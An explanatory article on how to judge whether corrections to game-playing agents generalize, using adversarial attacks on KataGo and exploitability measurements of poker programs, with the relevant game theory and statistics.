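# Measuring whether a correction to a game-playing agent generalizes

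## The agents, the exploits and what it means for a fix to generalize

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as Go, chess or poker. The best Go programs have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s, and they learned mostly by playing against themselves. But researchers have found tricks that make a very strong program lose repeatedly through the same mistake. Once a trick is public, the program's developers can train the program on it until the trick stops working. This change is a fix, or correction, and it generalizes if it removes the weakness behind the trick rather than only protecting against the examples the developers already had.

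The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source Go program whose main developer is David Wu. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacking program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. In December 2022, Wu began adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training. A corrected version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the old attacker in one test. The researchers then trained that attacker further against corrected versions of KataGo, and it won 188 of 400 games, even though KataGo searched over a hundred times as many positions per move as it had in its 50 straight wins. The two results are compatible because the first test used the old attacker and the second used one that had trained against the correction.

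### The Go that matters here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board.

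A group that encloses two separate empty points ("eyes") is permanently safe, because the opponent can fill only one at a time and a stone placed in either would have no liberties. Players call a group dead if it cannot escape capture against good play, even if it is still on the board. When opposing groups that lack two eyes fight, the side with more liberties usually captures first.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty points it surrounds. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

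### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo's neural network has two outputs that matter in play. The policy output gives a probability for each next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The network learns both through self-play, in which KataGo plays millions of games against itself. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that a longer search favoured, and the value estimate towards the actual result of the game.

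During a game the program does not simply play the policy's favourite. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree. From a position x where KataGo is to move, the walk goes to the next position c that has the highest score on

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over everything the search has explored from c onwards, π(c) is the policy's probability for the move that leads to c, S is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The V term favours moves that have looked good so far. The other term favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as S(c) grows. On the opponent's turns, the walk applies the same rule from the opponent's side.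 When the search budget runs out, KataGo tends to play the move it explored most.

Each of these steps is a visit, so the number of visits per move measures thinking time. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman beyond about 128 visits. But if the value estimates are wrong all the way along a line of play, averaging more of them does not help much until the search tree reaches the disaster those estimates missed.

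### An attacker with one opponent

An adversarial policy, or adversary, is an agent trained only to beat one particular opponent, the victim. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Unlike in self-play, only the adversary learns during training. It plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of the victim, a method Wang and colleagues call victim-play. Only the adversary's turns go into the training data, because the goal is to exploit the victim, not to imitate it.

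The adversary's search also differs from that of a normal Go program, which assumes that its opponent would choose moves much as it would itself. That assumption is reasonable in self-play but wrong here. Wherever the victim is to move in the search tree, the adversary feeds the position to the victim's network and samples a reply from the policy output. This models a victim without search almost perfectly, but it underestimates a victim that does search. A more faithful version runs the victim's entire search at each of those points, but that multiplies the computation by the victim's visit budget, and the team mostly used the sampling version.

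A newly initialized network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it would have little to learn from. The team therefore first trained its attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half of its games. After the attacker passed the strongest version, the team increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

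The researchers give the attacker "gray-box" access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but cannot see the weights, the learned numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. They judge an attack by its win rate and by the compute used to train it, since otherwise one could "attack" KataGo by training a better KataGo for longer. Their main adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days (a V100 GPU-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip), about 14% of what they estimate KataGo itself needed.

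The important condition for judging a fix is that the victim stays frozen while the adversary trains. An adversary trained before the correction has learned the habits of the old KataGo, and the corrected KataGo is a new victim. A match between the two shows how many of the old habits survive, but not what the same training method would find if someone ran it again against the corrected version.

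### The cyclic attack

The first adversary the team trained won on something like a technicality. Playing against KataGo without search, it reached positions in which KataGo passed even though KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it was trained with. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played. They ran the same training method against the patched program and found a quite different exploit.

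In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then closes a second, looser circle around the ring, often over a hundred moves or more, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it, and the adversary captures it by filling its last liberties.

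An expert player on the team worked through one such game, with KataGo as Black at 1,600 visits. The adversary opened poorly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. From move 20 the adversary built a compact group in one quarter of the board that any strong player would call dead. At move 74 it began to use those dead stones as the core of an encirclement. KataGo could still have rescued its ring and won by a huge margin until the adversary played move 189. A human with a few months' practice might have found the rescue. After that the ring could not be saved, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result. In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

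Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a human can defend by capturing the group inside the ring first, since it has few liberties and no way to get more. Amateurs manage this almost every time.

It is less certain why a program this strong misses it. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone, and that on a ring this information keeps circulating without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom penalize the error. An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits at least part of this hypothesis. They broke rings by changing the colour of a single stone, in positions where this changed neither the best move nor the safety of any group.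 The evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically. This links the misjudgment to the closed shape but does not establish that the network counts liberties more than once.

### Why the attacker is not simply a better player

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also ran the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. However, the adversary was still modelling its human opponents as if they were KataGo. The researchers doubt that an accurate model would have helped it much, but they did not test this.

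Few people would dispute that KataGo beats professionals, but the evidence is more indirect. An older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo later overtook ELF OpenGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This kind of cycle, also found in rock-paper-scissors, is called non-transitivity. It is surprising here because some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, can't represent this cycle because they put every player on a single scale and predict scores from the difference between two players' ratings. A program's rating is therefore almost useless as evidence that it has no exploit.

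### Four things a fix might cover

"KataGo has been fixed" could mean at least four things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

The narrowest claim is that the corrected program now beats **the same attacker**. A fixed test can establish this by pitting the corrected program against attackers or positions that were chosen before the fix and do not respond to it. But the test does not show why the old attacker fails. Partway through its training, the adversary of Wang and colleagues was beating the strongest KataGo network, run without search, but winning less and less often against a much weaker, very early one. The team's expert did not think the weak network understood the danger any better. It played many cautious moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A corrected program could pass a fixed test by the same kind of accident.

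A more useful fix would also cover **variants of the same exploit**. The ring can be larger or longer or sit elsewhere on the board, and the group inside it can take many shapes. Tseng and colleagues observe that such differences are subtle to a human and hardly change the defence, but they mattered to KataGo. The retrained attacker that won 188 of 400 games was still capturing rings, now along the middle of one side instead of in the corner. In a held-out test, the developers keep some attackers or positions out of the training that produces the fix. This test covers only the variants they thought to keep out. A re-attack goes further by training an attacker against the corrected program. Researchers have also alternated rounds of attack and repair to see whether the variants run out, and human players have tried to carry out the exploit by hand.

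A correction may also fail against **new kinds of exploit**. The rule against early passing stopped one trick completely but did nothing about rings. Corrected versions of KataGo later lost to the "gift attack", described in *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the follow-up research. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and the superko rule then prevents it from recapturing. A re-attack is unlikely to find new kinds of exploit unless it has some freedom to explore, and if it finds none, the search may just have been too short. The ideal measure would be exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game the best possible opponent could win from the agent, but nobody can calculate it for a game as large as Go.

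The last is **unchanged ordinary play**. A program that defended every group at every turn would be hard to trick but easy to beat in normal play, so developers check a corrected program in matches against its predecessor. These matches can miss damage too. The patched KataGo that could not pass early was about as strong as the original in head-to-head games. But Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched version had to play, lost its stones, and lost the game by 25.5 points. The researchers noticed the problem only because another of their adversaries had learned to set up seki.

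## What a test can prove about the worst case

A match tests an agent against one opponent. The claim that a fix generalizes also covers opponents that nobody has trained yet, and game theory has a measure for the worst of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, let u(σ, τ) be the average score of an agent σ against an opponent τ. The value of the game, v, is the average score σ's side would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of σ is

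ε(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

The minimum is taken over every possible opponent, and an opponent that achieves it is a best response to σ. An agent with zero exploitability gets at least the value of the game against any opponent.

Players usually swap sides between games, which simplifies the formula. In poker, the value then averages to zero, so exploitability is the average amount a best response wins per hand. In Go, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two perfect players who swap colours would average 1/2 each, so an agent's exploitability is the best attacker's win rate minus 1/2. The cyclic adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won over 97% of its games, so the version of KataGo it attacked has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

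It is "or more" because some other attacker might do better still. Any attacker α is one of the opponents in the formula, so the agent's score against α can't be lower than the minimum:

v − u(σ, α) ≤ ε(σ)

An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose the best known attack wins 97% of games before a fix and 5% after it. The old agent was very exploitable, but the new one could be just as exploitable by an attacker nobody has found. To prove that exploitability fell, the developers would need an upper bound for the new agent, which requires a calculation covering every opponent.

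### A worthless fix in rock-paper-scissors

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. An agent that always plays rock loses every game to an attacker that always plays paper. To fix this, its developer makes it always play scissors. The old attacker's win rate drops from 100% to 0%, but a new attacker that always plays rock now wins every game, so exploitability is 1 both before and after the fix.

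The same test also ranks better fixes below this one:

| Agent | Win rate of the old attacker (always paper) | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 100% | Paper | 1 |
| Always scissors | 0% | Rock | 1 |
| Rock or scissors, half the time each | 50% | Rock | 0.5 |
| Rock, paper or scissors, a third of the time each | 33% | Any | 0 |

Nobody can exploit the agent in the last row, yet it loses a third of its games against paper. A developer who chose between fixes by the old attacker's win rate would therefore reject this agent and pick the worthless fix. If the developer then answered rock with paper, and scissors with rock, the agent would be back where it started after three fixes, even though each one passed its test.

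Go is much more complex than this, and a network that learns to save one ring may well learn something about rings in general, but the old attacker's win rate can't show whether it did.

### Poker programs with a known worst case

Poker researchers have gone furthest in comparing test results with the true worst case. In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other's bet) or raise. The limit version fixes the size of each raise but still has about 9.17 × 10^17 game states. A computer that examined three billion states per second would need about ten years to examine them all.

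Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a way to calculate exact best responses. The standard calculation works backwards from the end of each hand. It weights each set of cards the opponent could hold by how likely the opponent's strategy was to reach that point with them. It chooses the most valuable action on the best responder's turns, and adds up the values of the branches when the opponent acts or cards are dealt.

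The team kept this logic but removed the repeated work. They visited only the public states, meaning the bets and shared cards an onlooker would see, and handled all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together at each one. They estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting hands by strength made evaluating the endings 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces that needed 76 processor-days in total, so 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

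The method was applied to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Results are measured in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of the larger forced opening bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

| Program | Result against the competition's top program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
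| Rockhopper (the top program) | 0 | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Programs with strong head-to-head results were not reliably hard to exploit. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as the two Hyperborean programs that nearly matched its head-to-head results. PULPO won a separate event in the same competition, based on total winnings against the field, but was the second most exploitable program in the table. The two measures have some relation, since Littlerock did worst on both. But exploitability varied almost threefold among the top five programs, whose match results were within 9 milliblinds of each other.

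The exact calculation also revealed a form of overfitting. To build most of these programs, developers run an algorithm that approaches perfect play in a smaller version of poker, which groups similar hands together, and then use the resulting strategy in the real game. As the algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the small game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Anyone who could measure exploitability only in the small game would have seen steady progress. A Go developer who trains a fix on a collection of positions and then checks it on similar positions runs the same risk.

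The exploitability of the University of Alberta's own entries fell consistently over four years. Match results could not have shown this, because exploitability also takes into account opponents that never entered a competition.

### Approaching the worst case in larger games

No-limit poker, in which players can bet any amount they have left, has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) instead used an attacker that needs little computation, which they call local best response. It needs access to the victim's strategy, meaning the probability that the victim takes each action with each hand. It starts by treating all the hands the victim could hold as equally likely. After each of the victim's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability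 that the victim would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

To choose its own action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that nobody will bet again after that. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of having the better hand at the end. Calling is then worth

w · P − (1 − w) · c

Raising by a is worth

f · P + (1 − f) · [w′ · (P + a) − (1 − w′) · (c + a)]

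where f is the chance that the victim folds and w′ is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The attacker takes the most valuable option, or folds if none is worth more than zero. This is crude poker, but it is legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a best response would.

The three best programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 milliblinds per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, but local best response won 4,020 per hand from Slumbot, which came second, and 3,302 from Act1, which came third. With 97.5% confidence, they found that every competition program they tested could be exploited for more than 3,180 per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, so this looks like another case where the match winner has the worse worst case. However, 4,020 and 3,302 are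 only lower bounds, and a better attacker might reverse the order.

The result depended heavily on the attacker's settings. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won 763 from Slumbot. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two rounds and bet only afterwards, it won 3,763. It did worse with more freedom because it greedily made large bets before it knew much about Slumbot's cards. Slumbot was the same program both times. If someone had modified it after a test with the restricted attacker and then tested it with the freer one, the drop from 3,763 to 763 would have looked like a very successful fix.

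Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but had trained with only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and everything the player has left. Local best response lost 536 milliblinds per hand when restricted to those bets. An exact best response under the same restriction won 90, so the program was quite robust within the betting it had trained on. But local best response won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes. Each of the three results is a correct lower bound on the same program's exploitability.

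The program's weakness was that it treated an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one of similar size. Lisý and Bowling tried a softer version of this rule, which chooses randomly between familiar sizes, but the attacker still won 1,981.

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker, but the idea behind it is general. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, fixing the opponent's strategy turns the game into a single-agent problem, so any single-agent learning method can be used to search for a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method close to the one that beat KataGo. In card games, its attacker also samples the victim's hidden cards according to their exact probabilities.

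Timbers and colleagues first tested their attacker on seven games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. The victims were strategies from an algorithm stopped well short of perfect play, and the attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of their true exploitability. In no-limit poker, it won 1,259 milliblinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, less than a third of what the simpler poker-specific attacker had won from the original. Timbers and colleagues point out that their attacker had no hand-tuned instruction to wait until the third round, and that it beat the simpler attacker's results when that attacker also lacked the instruction. Still, an attacker that comes very close to the worst case in small games can miss most of it in a large one.

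In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. The versions differed in how they learned their value estimates. The original won only 23% of its games against the modified version, but the attacker beat the original about 20% of the time and the modified version 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that the original, though weaker, was less exploitable.

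An agent's exploitability is defined by how well a best response does against it. A copy of the victim would win half its games, so a best response to either version must win at least half. Win rates of 20% and 40% are both below this, so they don't measure exploitability. They do show that this method, with this much training, won more often against one version than the other.

The team then changed the training so that the attacker faced AlphaZero with one search step per move, then 10, and so on up to 800. This raised the estimate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues give separate figures of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 steps. By either account, AlphaZero was not as safe as it had looked before the attacker's training changed, though AlphaZero itself had stayed the same.

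### How hard an agent is to beat

Even if someone could calculate exploitability for Go, it would be a poor guide to progress. If an agent always gives the same reply in the same position and has one losing line with each colour, an attacker who knows those lines wins every game. That agent is exactly as exploitable as one that resigns on move one. A fix could therefore close every other losing line without changing the agent's exploitability. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo must have weak spots somewhere, since perfect play is intractable in a game this complex. The practical question is how hard they are to find.

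Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent who did not know a poker program's full strategy in advance could win as much as they had calculated. In Leduc poker, a miniature game used in research, Timbers and colleagues compared an agent that always folds with one that uses a partly solved strategy. The agents' exact exploitabilities were nearly equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker found the partly solved strategy harder to exploit.

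Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness that try to capture this difficulty.

**Human robustness** is a measure of whether a person could have avoided the program's mistakes. In this test, an all-knowing observer can stop the game at any point and ask a human of ordinary skill to make some decisions in the program's place. The program is human-robust if there are no points where the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome, which in Go means turning a loss into a win.

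The definition needs an observer because an amateur can't be expected to know when a superhuman program is about to blunder. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as needlessly capturing dead stones, which beginners would give up as they improved. The definition also has to name a set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because one can always imagine an all-powerful opponent that resigns whenever it detects a human at the board.

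A repeatable blunder that an amateur would avoid, such as losing a ring, is enough to refute a claim of human robustness. None of the fixes Tseng and colleagues studied achieves human robustness. Confirming such a claim would be far harder, because it requires checking every opponent in the set. The definition is about humans defending in the program's place, not whether humans can carry out the attack.

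**Training-compute robustness** is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. Let π be an agent with a fixed amount of computation per move. Let T be the set of possible ways to train an attacker, C(t) the compute that method t uses, and π_t the attacker it produces. The robustness of π at level p is

R_p(π) = min { C(t) : t ∈ T and π_t beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games }

The attacker may not use more computation per move than π does. Dividing by the compute used to train π gives a relative version with no units.

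Experiments can only provide an upper bound on a victim's relative robustness. If one method produces a successful attacker, the least compute needed is no more than that method used. But nobody can try every method, so there may always be another that needs less. The gift attack, for example, won 91% of its games after training with 6% of its victim's compute. The victim's relative robustness at the 9% level, with the search settings of that test, is therefore at most 0.06.

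Some bounds on relative robustness can be worked out without an experiment. At the 50% level it can't exceed 1, because repeating the victim's own training would produce an equal player that wins half the games. If attackers can copy the victim's weights, that value is zero, because the copy needs no training. The definition is therefore useful only when it also specifies what access the attacker has.

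A failed attack gives no bound on the minimum in the formula, because that minimum is over all methods and the attack tried only one, with one budget. If the minimum resources needed for any known attack rise tenfold after a fix, the fix has made the known methods harder to use, but the true minimum may have risen by less, or not at all.

Tseng and colleagues define **inference-compute robustness** as the rate at which the victim's win rate against an attacker rises as the victim gets more computation per move. For many attackers, they use the slowest rate. For comparison, they play the victim against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget, which shows how much extra computation helps against an ordinary opponent. If it helps much less against an attacker, the search is failing to correct the mistake that the attacker exploits.

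None of the corrected programs did well on this measure against the strongest attackers. They did fairly well against the gift attacker, even though it beat them with little compute at lower search levels and exploited a mistake that any amateur would avoid. So a program can look robust by one of these definitions and fail the other two.

### What a run of games without a loss shows

The attacks described so far succeeded, which makes them easy to interpret. Developers who have just fixed a program usually have a series of games in which the old attacker never won. Even against that attacker, the program's true loss rate may not be zero.

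Suppose the corrected program loses each game with probability q. The chance that it gets through n games without a loss is (1 − q)^n. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that Tseng and colleagues also use, sets its upper limit at the value of q for which this chance is 2.5%:

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The figure is 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% error equally between the two ends. The upper limit on the loss rate is about 7% after 0 losses in 50 games and about 1.8% after 0 in 200. Getting it below 1% takes 368 games without a loss.

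The corrected KataGo's 50 straight wins over the old cyclic attacker are therefore compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. That limit applies only to the old attacker and the settings of that test. The retrained attacker later won 47% of its games. More games against the old attacker would have narrowed the interval but provided no more information about the new one.

The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. If both programs are deterministic and always start from the same position, they will play the same game 50 times, which amounts to one observation. Randomly varying the opening moves helps produce different games, but the loss rate is then an average over those openings, and an attacker can choose which line to play. Suppose the program loses one game in 200 because of a single line of play, and always answers that line the same way. A test of 200 games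 could easily miss that line, but an attacker who finds it and can steer the game into it will win every time.

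## Fixed tests: old attackers and stored positions

David Wu's correction to KataGo, begun in mid-December 2022, was to start about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This method is called positional adversarial training. KataGo plays both sides from the starting position onwards, so no attacker takes part. If one side neglects its ring and the other captures it, training on the result helps correct KataGo's estimate that the ring was safe. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

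Wu picked the positions by hand from games that the original cyclic attacker had played. Wang and colleagues report that he also spent hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or of eyes that looked false but were real. A network trained only on doomed rings might learn that every ring is doomed. Wu wasn't sure that including the positions at "that tiny rate" would have any effect. Go players online later found other forms of the ring, which were also added to the training, and the share of training that used such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

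The method had worked before on the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening sequence that KataGo misplayed until Wu added a large collection of its variations to the training.

### The original attacker against the corrected network

The last large network from before the correction lost all 50 of its games to the original attacker at 200 visits. Wang and colleagues then tested a network of the same design from May 2023:

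| Visits per move | Games | Wins for the original attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,050 | 119 (5.8%) |
| 32 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0 |

Zero losses in 400 games puts the upper limit on the loss rate at about 0.9%. Even without search, the network usually beat an attacker that had won all 1,048 of its games against an earlier KataGo without search. The team's web page of games from these matches, *Early adversarial training*, attributes this to better defence of the ring.

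The attacker's win rate fell gradually over months against three network designs, which all learn from the same pool of self-play games. The designs improved at roughly the same rate relative to the amount of data they had trained on, so the improvement probably came from the new positions rather than from a change in any one design.

The correction worked very well against this attacker. But the same network lost 47% of its games after the attacker trained against it, so the correction was too narrow in some way. The rest of this section is about whether a fixed test could have shown this without training a new attacker.

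### Testing on the training material

By early 2024, Tseng and colleagues had two new attackers that beat KataGo's December 2023 network. One used the gift attack. The other, which they call the continuous attacker because they kept switching its victim to the latest KataGo during training, captured rings. They disclosed both, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. The team then ran the two attackers against a network from May 2024:

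| Attacker | Visits per move | Wins against December 2023 network | Wins against May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous (rings) | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% (200 games) |

The new positions almost certainly caused the steep drop in the continuous attacker's win rate. Until its positions entered the training, that attacker had worked against every KataGo network of this design that the team tried. The evidence is weaker for the gift attacker. It had worked only against recent networks, so its strategy may have fit the December 2023 network so closely that a few more months of ordinary training would have disrupted it too.

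But KataGo had learned its defense from the same two attackers that were now used to test it. The continuous attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, with a distinctive pair of cuts. KataGo could have learned how to count the liberties of a ring or just to be careful around that particular shape, and either would bring the attacker's win rate down to 3%. Testing KataGo against an attacker that builds a different shape could distinguish between these explanations. When the team trained one against the May 2024 network, it won more than half its games with a larger, oblong ring.

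The test still has some value because it shows that KataGo learned what it was taught and could use it in a real game. KataGo had trained on isolated positions while playing both sides, whereas the test consisted of whole games against an opponent that steered towards the trap. Training on a badly chosen set of positions might not have helped even in this test.

### Attackers trained against other programs

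A better fixed test uses attackers that had nothing to do with the correction. Tseng and colleagues had some available because they had also produced their own corrected KataGo, v9, through nine rounds of attack and repair that started from KataGo's June 2022 network. At the end, they trained an attacker, a9, against v9. The official KataGo of December 2023 had never trained on a9's games, and a9 had never trained against that KataGo, so a match between them works as a held-out test even though a9 is slightly newer.

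The team ran many such matches between attackers and victims that had never met in training. These are some of them:

| Attacker | Trained against | Tested against | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | v9 | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 | 66% |
| a9 | v9 | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 36% |
| Atari attacker | v9 | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 | 4% |
| Original cyclic attacker | KataGo, June 2022 | Vision transformer | 512 | 2.5% |
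| Gift attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo, June 2022 | 4 | 0% |
| Gift attacker | KataGo, December 2023 | Vision transformer | 4 | 0% |

(The atari attacker captures rings while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture, which Go players call atari. The vision transformer is a Go program that the team trained from scratch with a different kind of network.)

The most informative result here is the December 2023 network's 36% loss rate against a9, a ring attacker it had never seen. The network had trained on ring positions for a year, and it was playing at a search setting where KataGo is far stronger than any human. The ring a9 builds has a small, diamond-shaped group inside it, a difference that hardly matters to a human defender. This test alone is enough to reject the claim that the correction covered rings in general, and it required no further training.

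However, the atari attacker also won only 4% against the same network. If that had been the only held-out attacker, the correction would have looked close to complete. The same thing happens in the other direction, where the continuous attacker, which had trained against the December 2023 KataGo, won just 5% against v9, while a9 won 59% against v9 at 4,096 visits. A corrected program that loses to a held-out attacker has clearly failed to generalize its correction, but one that wins may only have faced an attacker too closely fitted to another victim.

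Attackers do become fitted in this way. When the researchers retrained the original cyclic attacker against the corrected networks, it learned to beat them, but its win rate against KataGo's older June 2022 network fell from over 97% to 55.8%.

### A hole the attackers missed

The gift attacker won no games against the June 2022 KataGo, even though that program was playing with only four visits. However, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attacker's games. It therefore seems likely that these networks already had the weakness, but the attacker could not lead them into positions that exposed it.

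A game on *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, suggests why. The December 2023 network first offers two stones at move 206, when this does no harm. At move 263 the attacker completes an eye at the top of the board, which makes any further gift there dangerous. The network makes that gift at move 344, and a group that should have died survives. The network is still ahead at that point and loses the game only after another gift on the left side at move 366. The attacker's plan depends on the opponent cooperating for more than 300 moves. A network with slightly different habits may deviate from this sequence early, even if it would make the same blunder at the end.

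A program can therefore pass a suite made up entirely of old attackers and still have the weakness they exploited. Stored positions avoid this problem by starting at the point of the blunder. Wang and colleagues built a small set of these positions from games KataGo had lost. For each game, their Go expert found the last position from which KataGo could still win, favouring positions with clearly right and clearly wrong moves. A new network passes if it chooses a right move, which anyone can check without playing out a game.

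Stored positions have the opposite problem, because they don't show whether the program would reach them in a game. A corrected KataGo might lose fewer games because it judges rings better or because it makes fewer of them. Wang and colleagues compare the second case to a person who avoids poisonous mushrooms by disliking all mushrooms. A program that only makes fewer rings would do well in matches and badly on stored rings, so a suite with both kinds of test can separate the two cases.

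### A hybrid network and a borrowed attacker

The same caution applies to fixes that change the network's architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Information about one side of a large ring has to pass through many layers to reach the other side. A transformer layer can draw on any point of the board directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents ResTNet, which combines both kinds of layer in a repeating pattern of two residual blocks to process local information and one transformer block to connect distant points.

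On a set of ring positions, ResTNet's mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimated and the correct value) was 1.07, down from 2.58 for the network without the change. The estimated chance that the cyclic attacker succeeds fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. ResTNet also predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 80.01% of the time, up from 59.15%. A ladder is a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board, and its outcome depends on stones at the far end. Ladders have little in common with rings except that both require the network to connect distant points, so the ladder result suggests that the new design improved more than the response to one attack.

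The remaining error is large, though. Programs in the AlphaZero tradition usually score positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the reported errors use this scale, a network that scored every position 0 would have an error of 1, slightly lower than ResTNet's. That would mean ResTNet is no longer confidently wrong about rings but still hasn't learned to judge them.

The attacker in this test had also trained against KataGo, not ResTNet. Such an attacker can reveal little about a new architecture's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic attacker at 512 visits, but 78% at 65,536 visits after the attacker had trained against it. ResTNet's 23.91% could rise as sharply if an attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues add that the network in the first version of the ResTNet work learned from existing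 games by humans and other programs instead of from self-play, and that its developers had not validated its playing strength or released its weights. Without the weights, outsiders can't train an attacker against it. The later version of the work lists tests with other adversarial strategies as future work.

### Positions that differ by one stone

An agent may get a ring position wrong because of the ring, because the position is unusual in other ways, or because it is difficult. Matched pairs of positions help narrow down the cause. In these pairs, like the ones Wang and colleagues made for KataGo, a tiny change breaks the ring but leaves everything that matters to a Go player the same.

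Tseng and colleagues made such a pair for their vision transformer on an 11×11 board. Black is winning in the ring position, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The difficulty of the position can hardly explain a gap of 78 points. The short distances on the small board also make it less plausible that the network was too shallow to carry information all the way around the ring. At 2,048 visits, the estimate for White in the ring position was down to 6.5%, so a test of this kind has to keep the number of visits fixed for its results to be comparable.

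Matched pairs are a good way to test a fix. If the network has learned to judge rings, its estimate for the position with the ring should move towards its estimate for the position with the ring broken, and towards the truth. But the pairs have to include safe rings as well as doomed ones, because a network that treated every ring as doomed would pass every test with a doomed ring and fail the ones with a safe ring. Wu included contrasting examples in the training for the same reason. One of Wang and colleagues' pairs had a safe ring.

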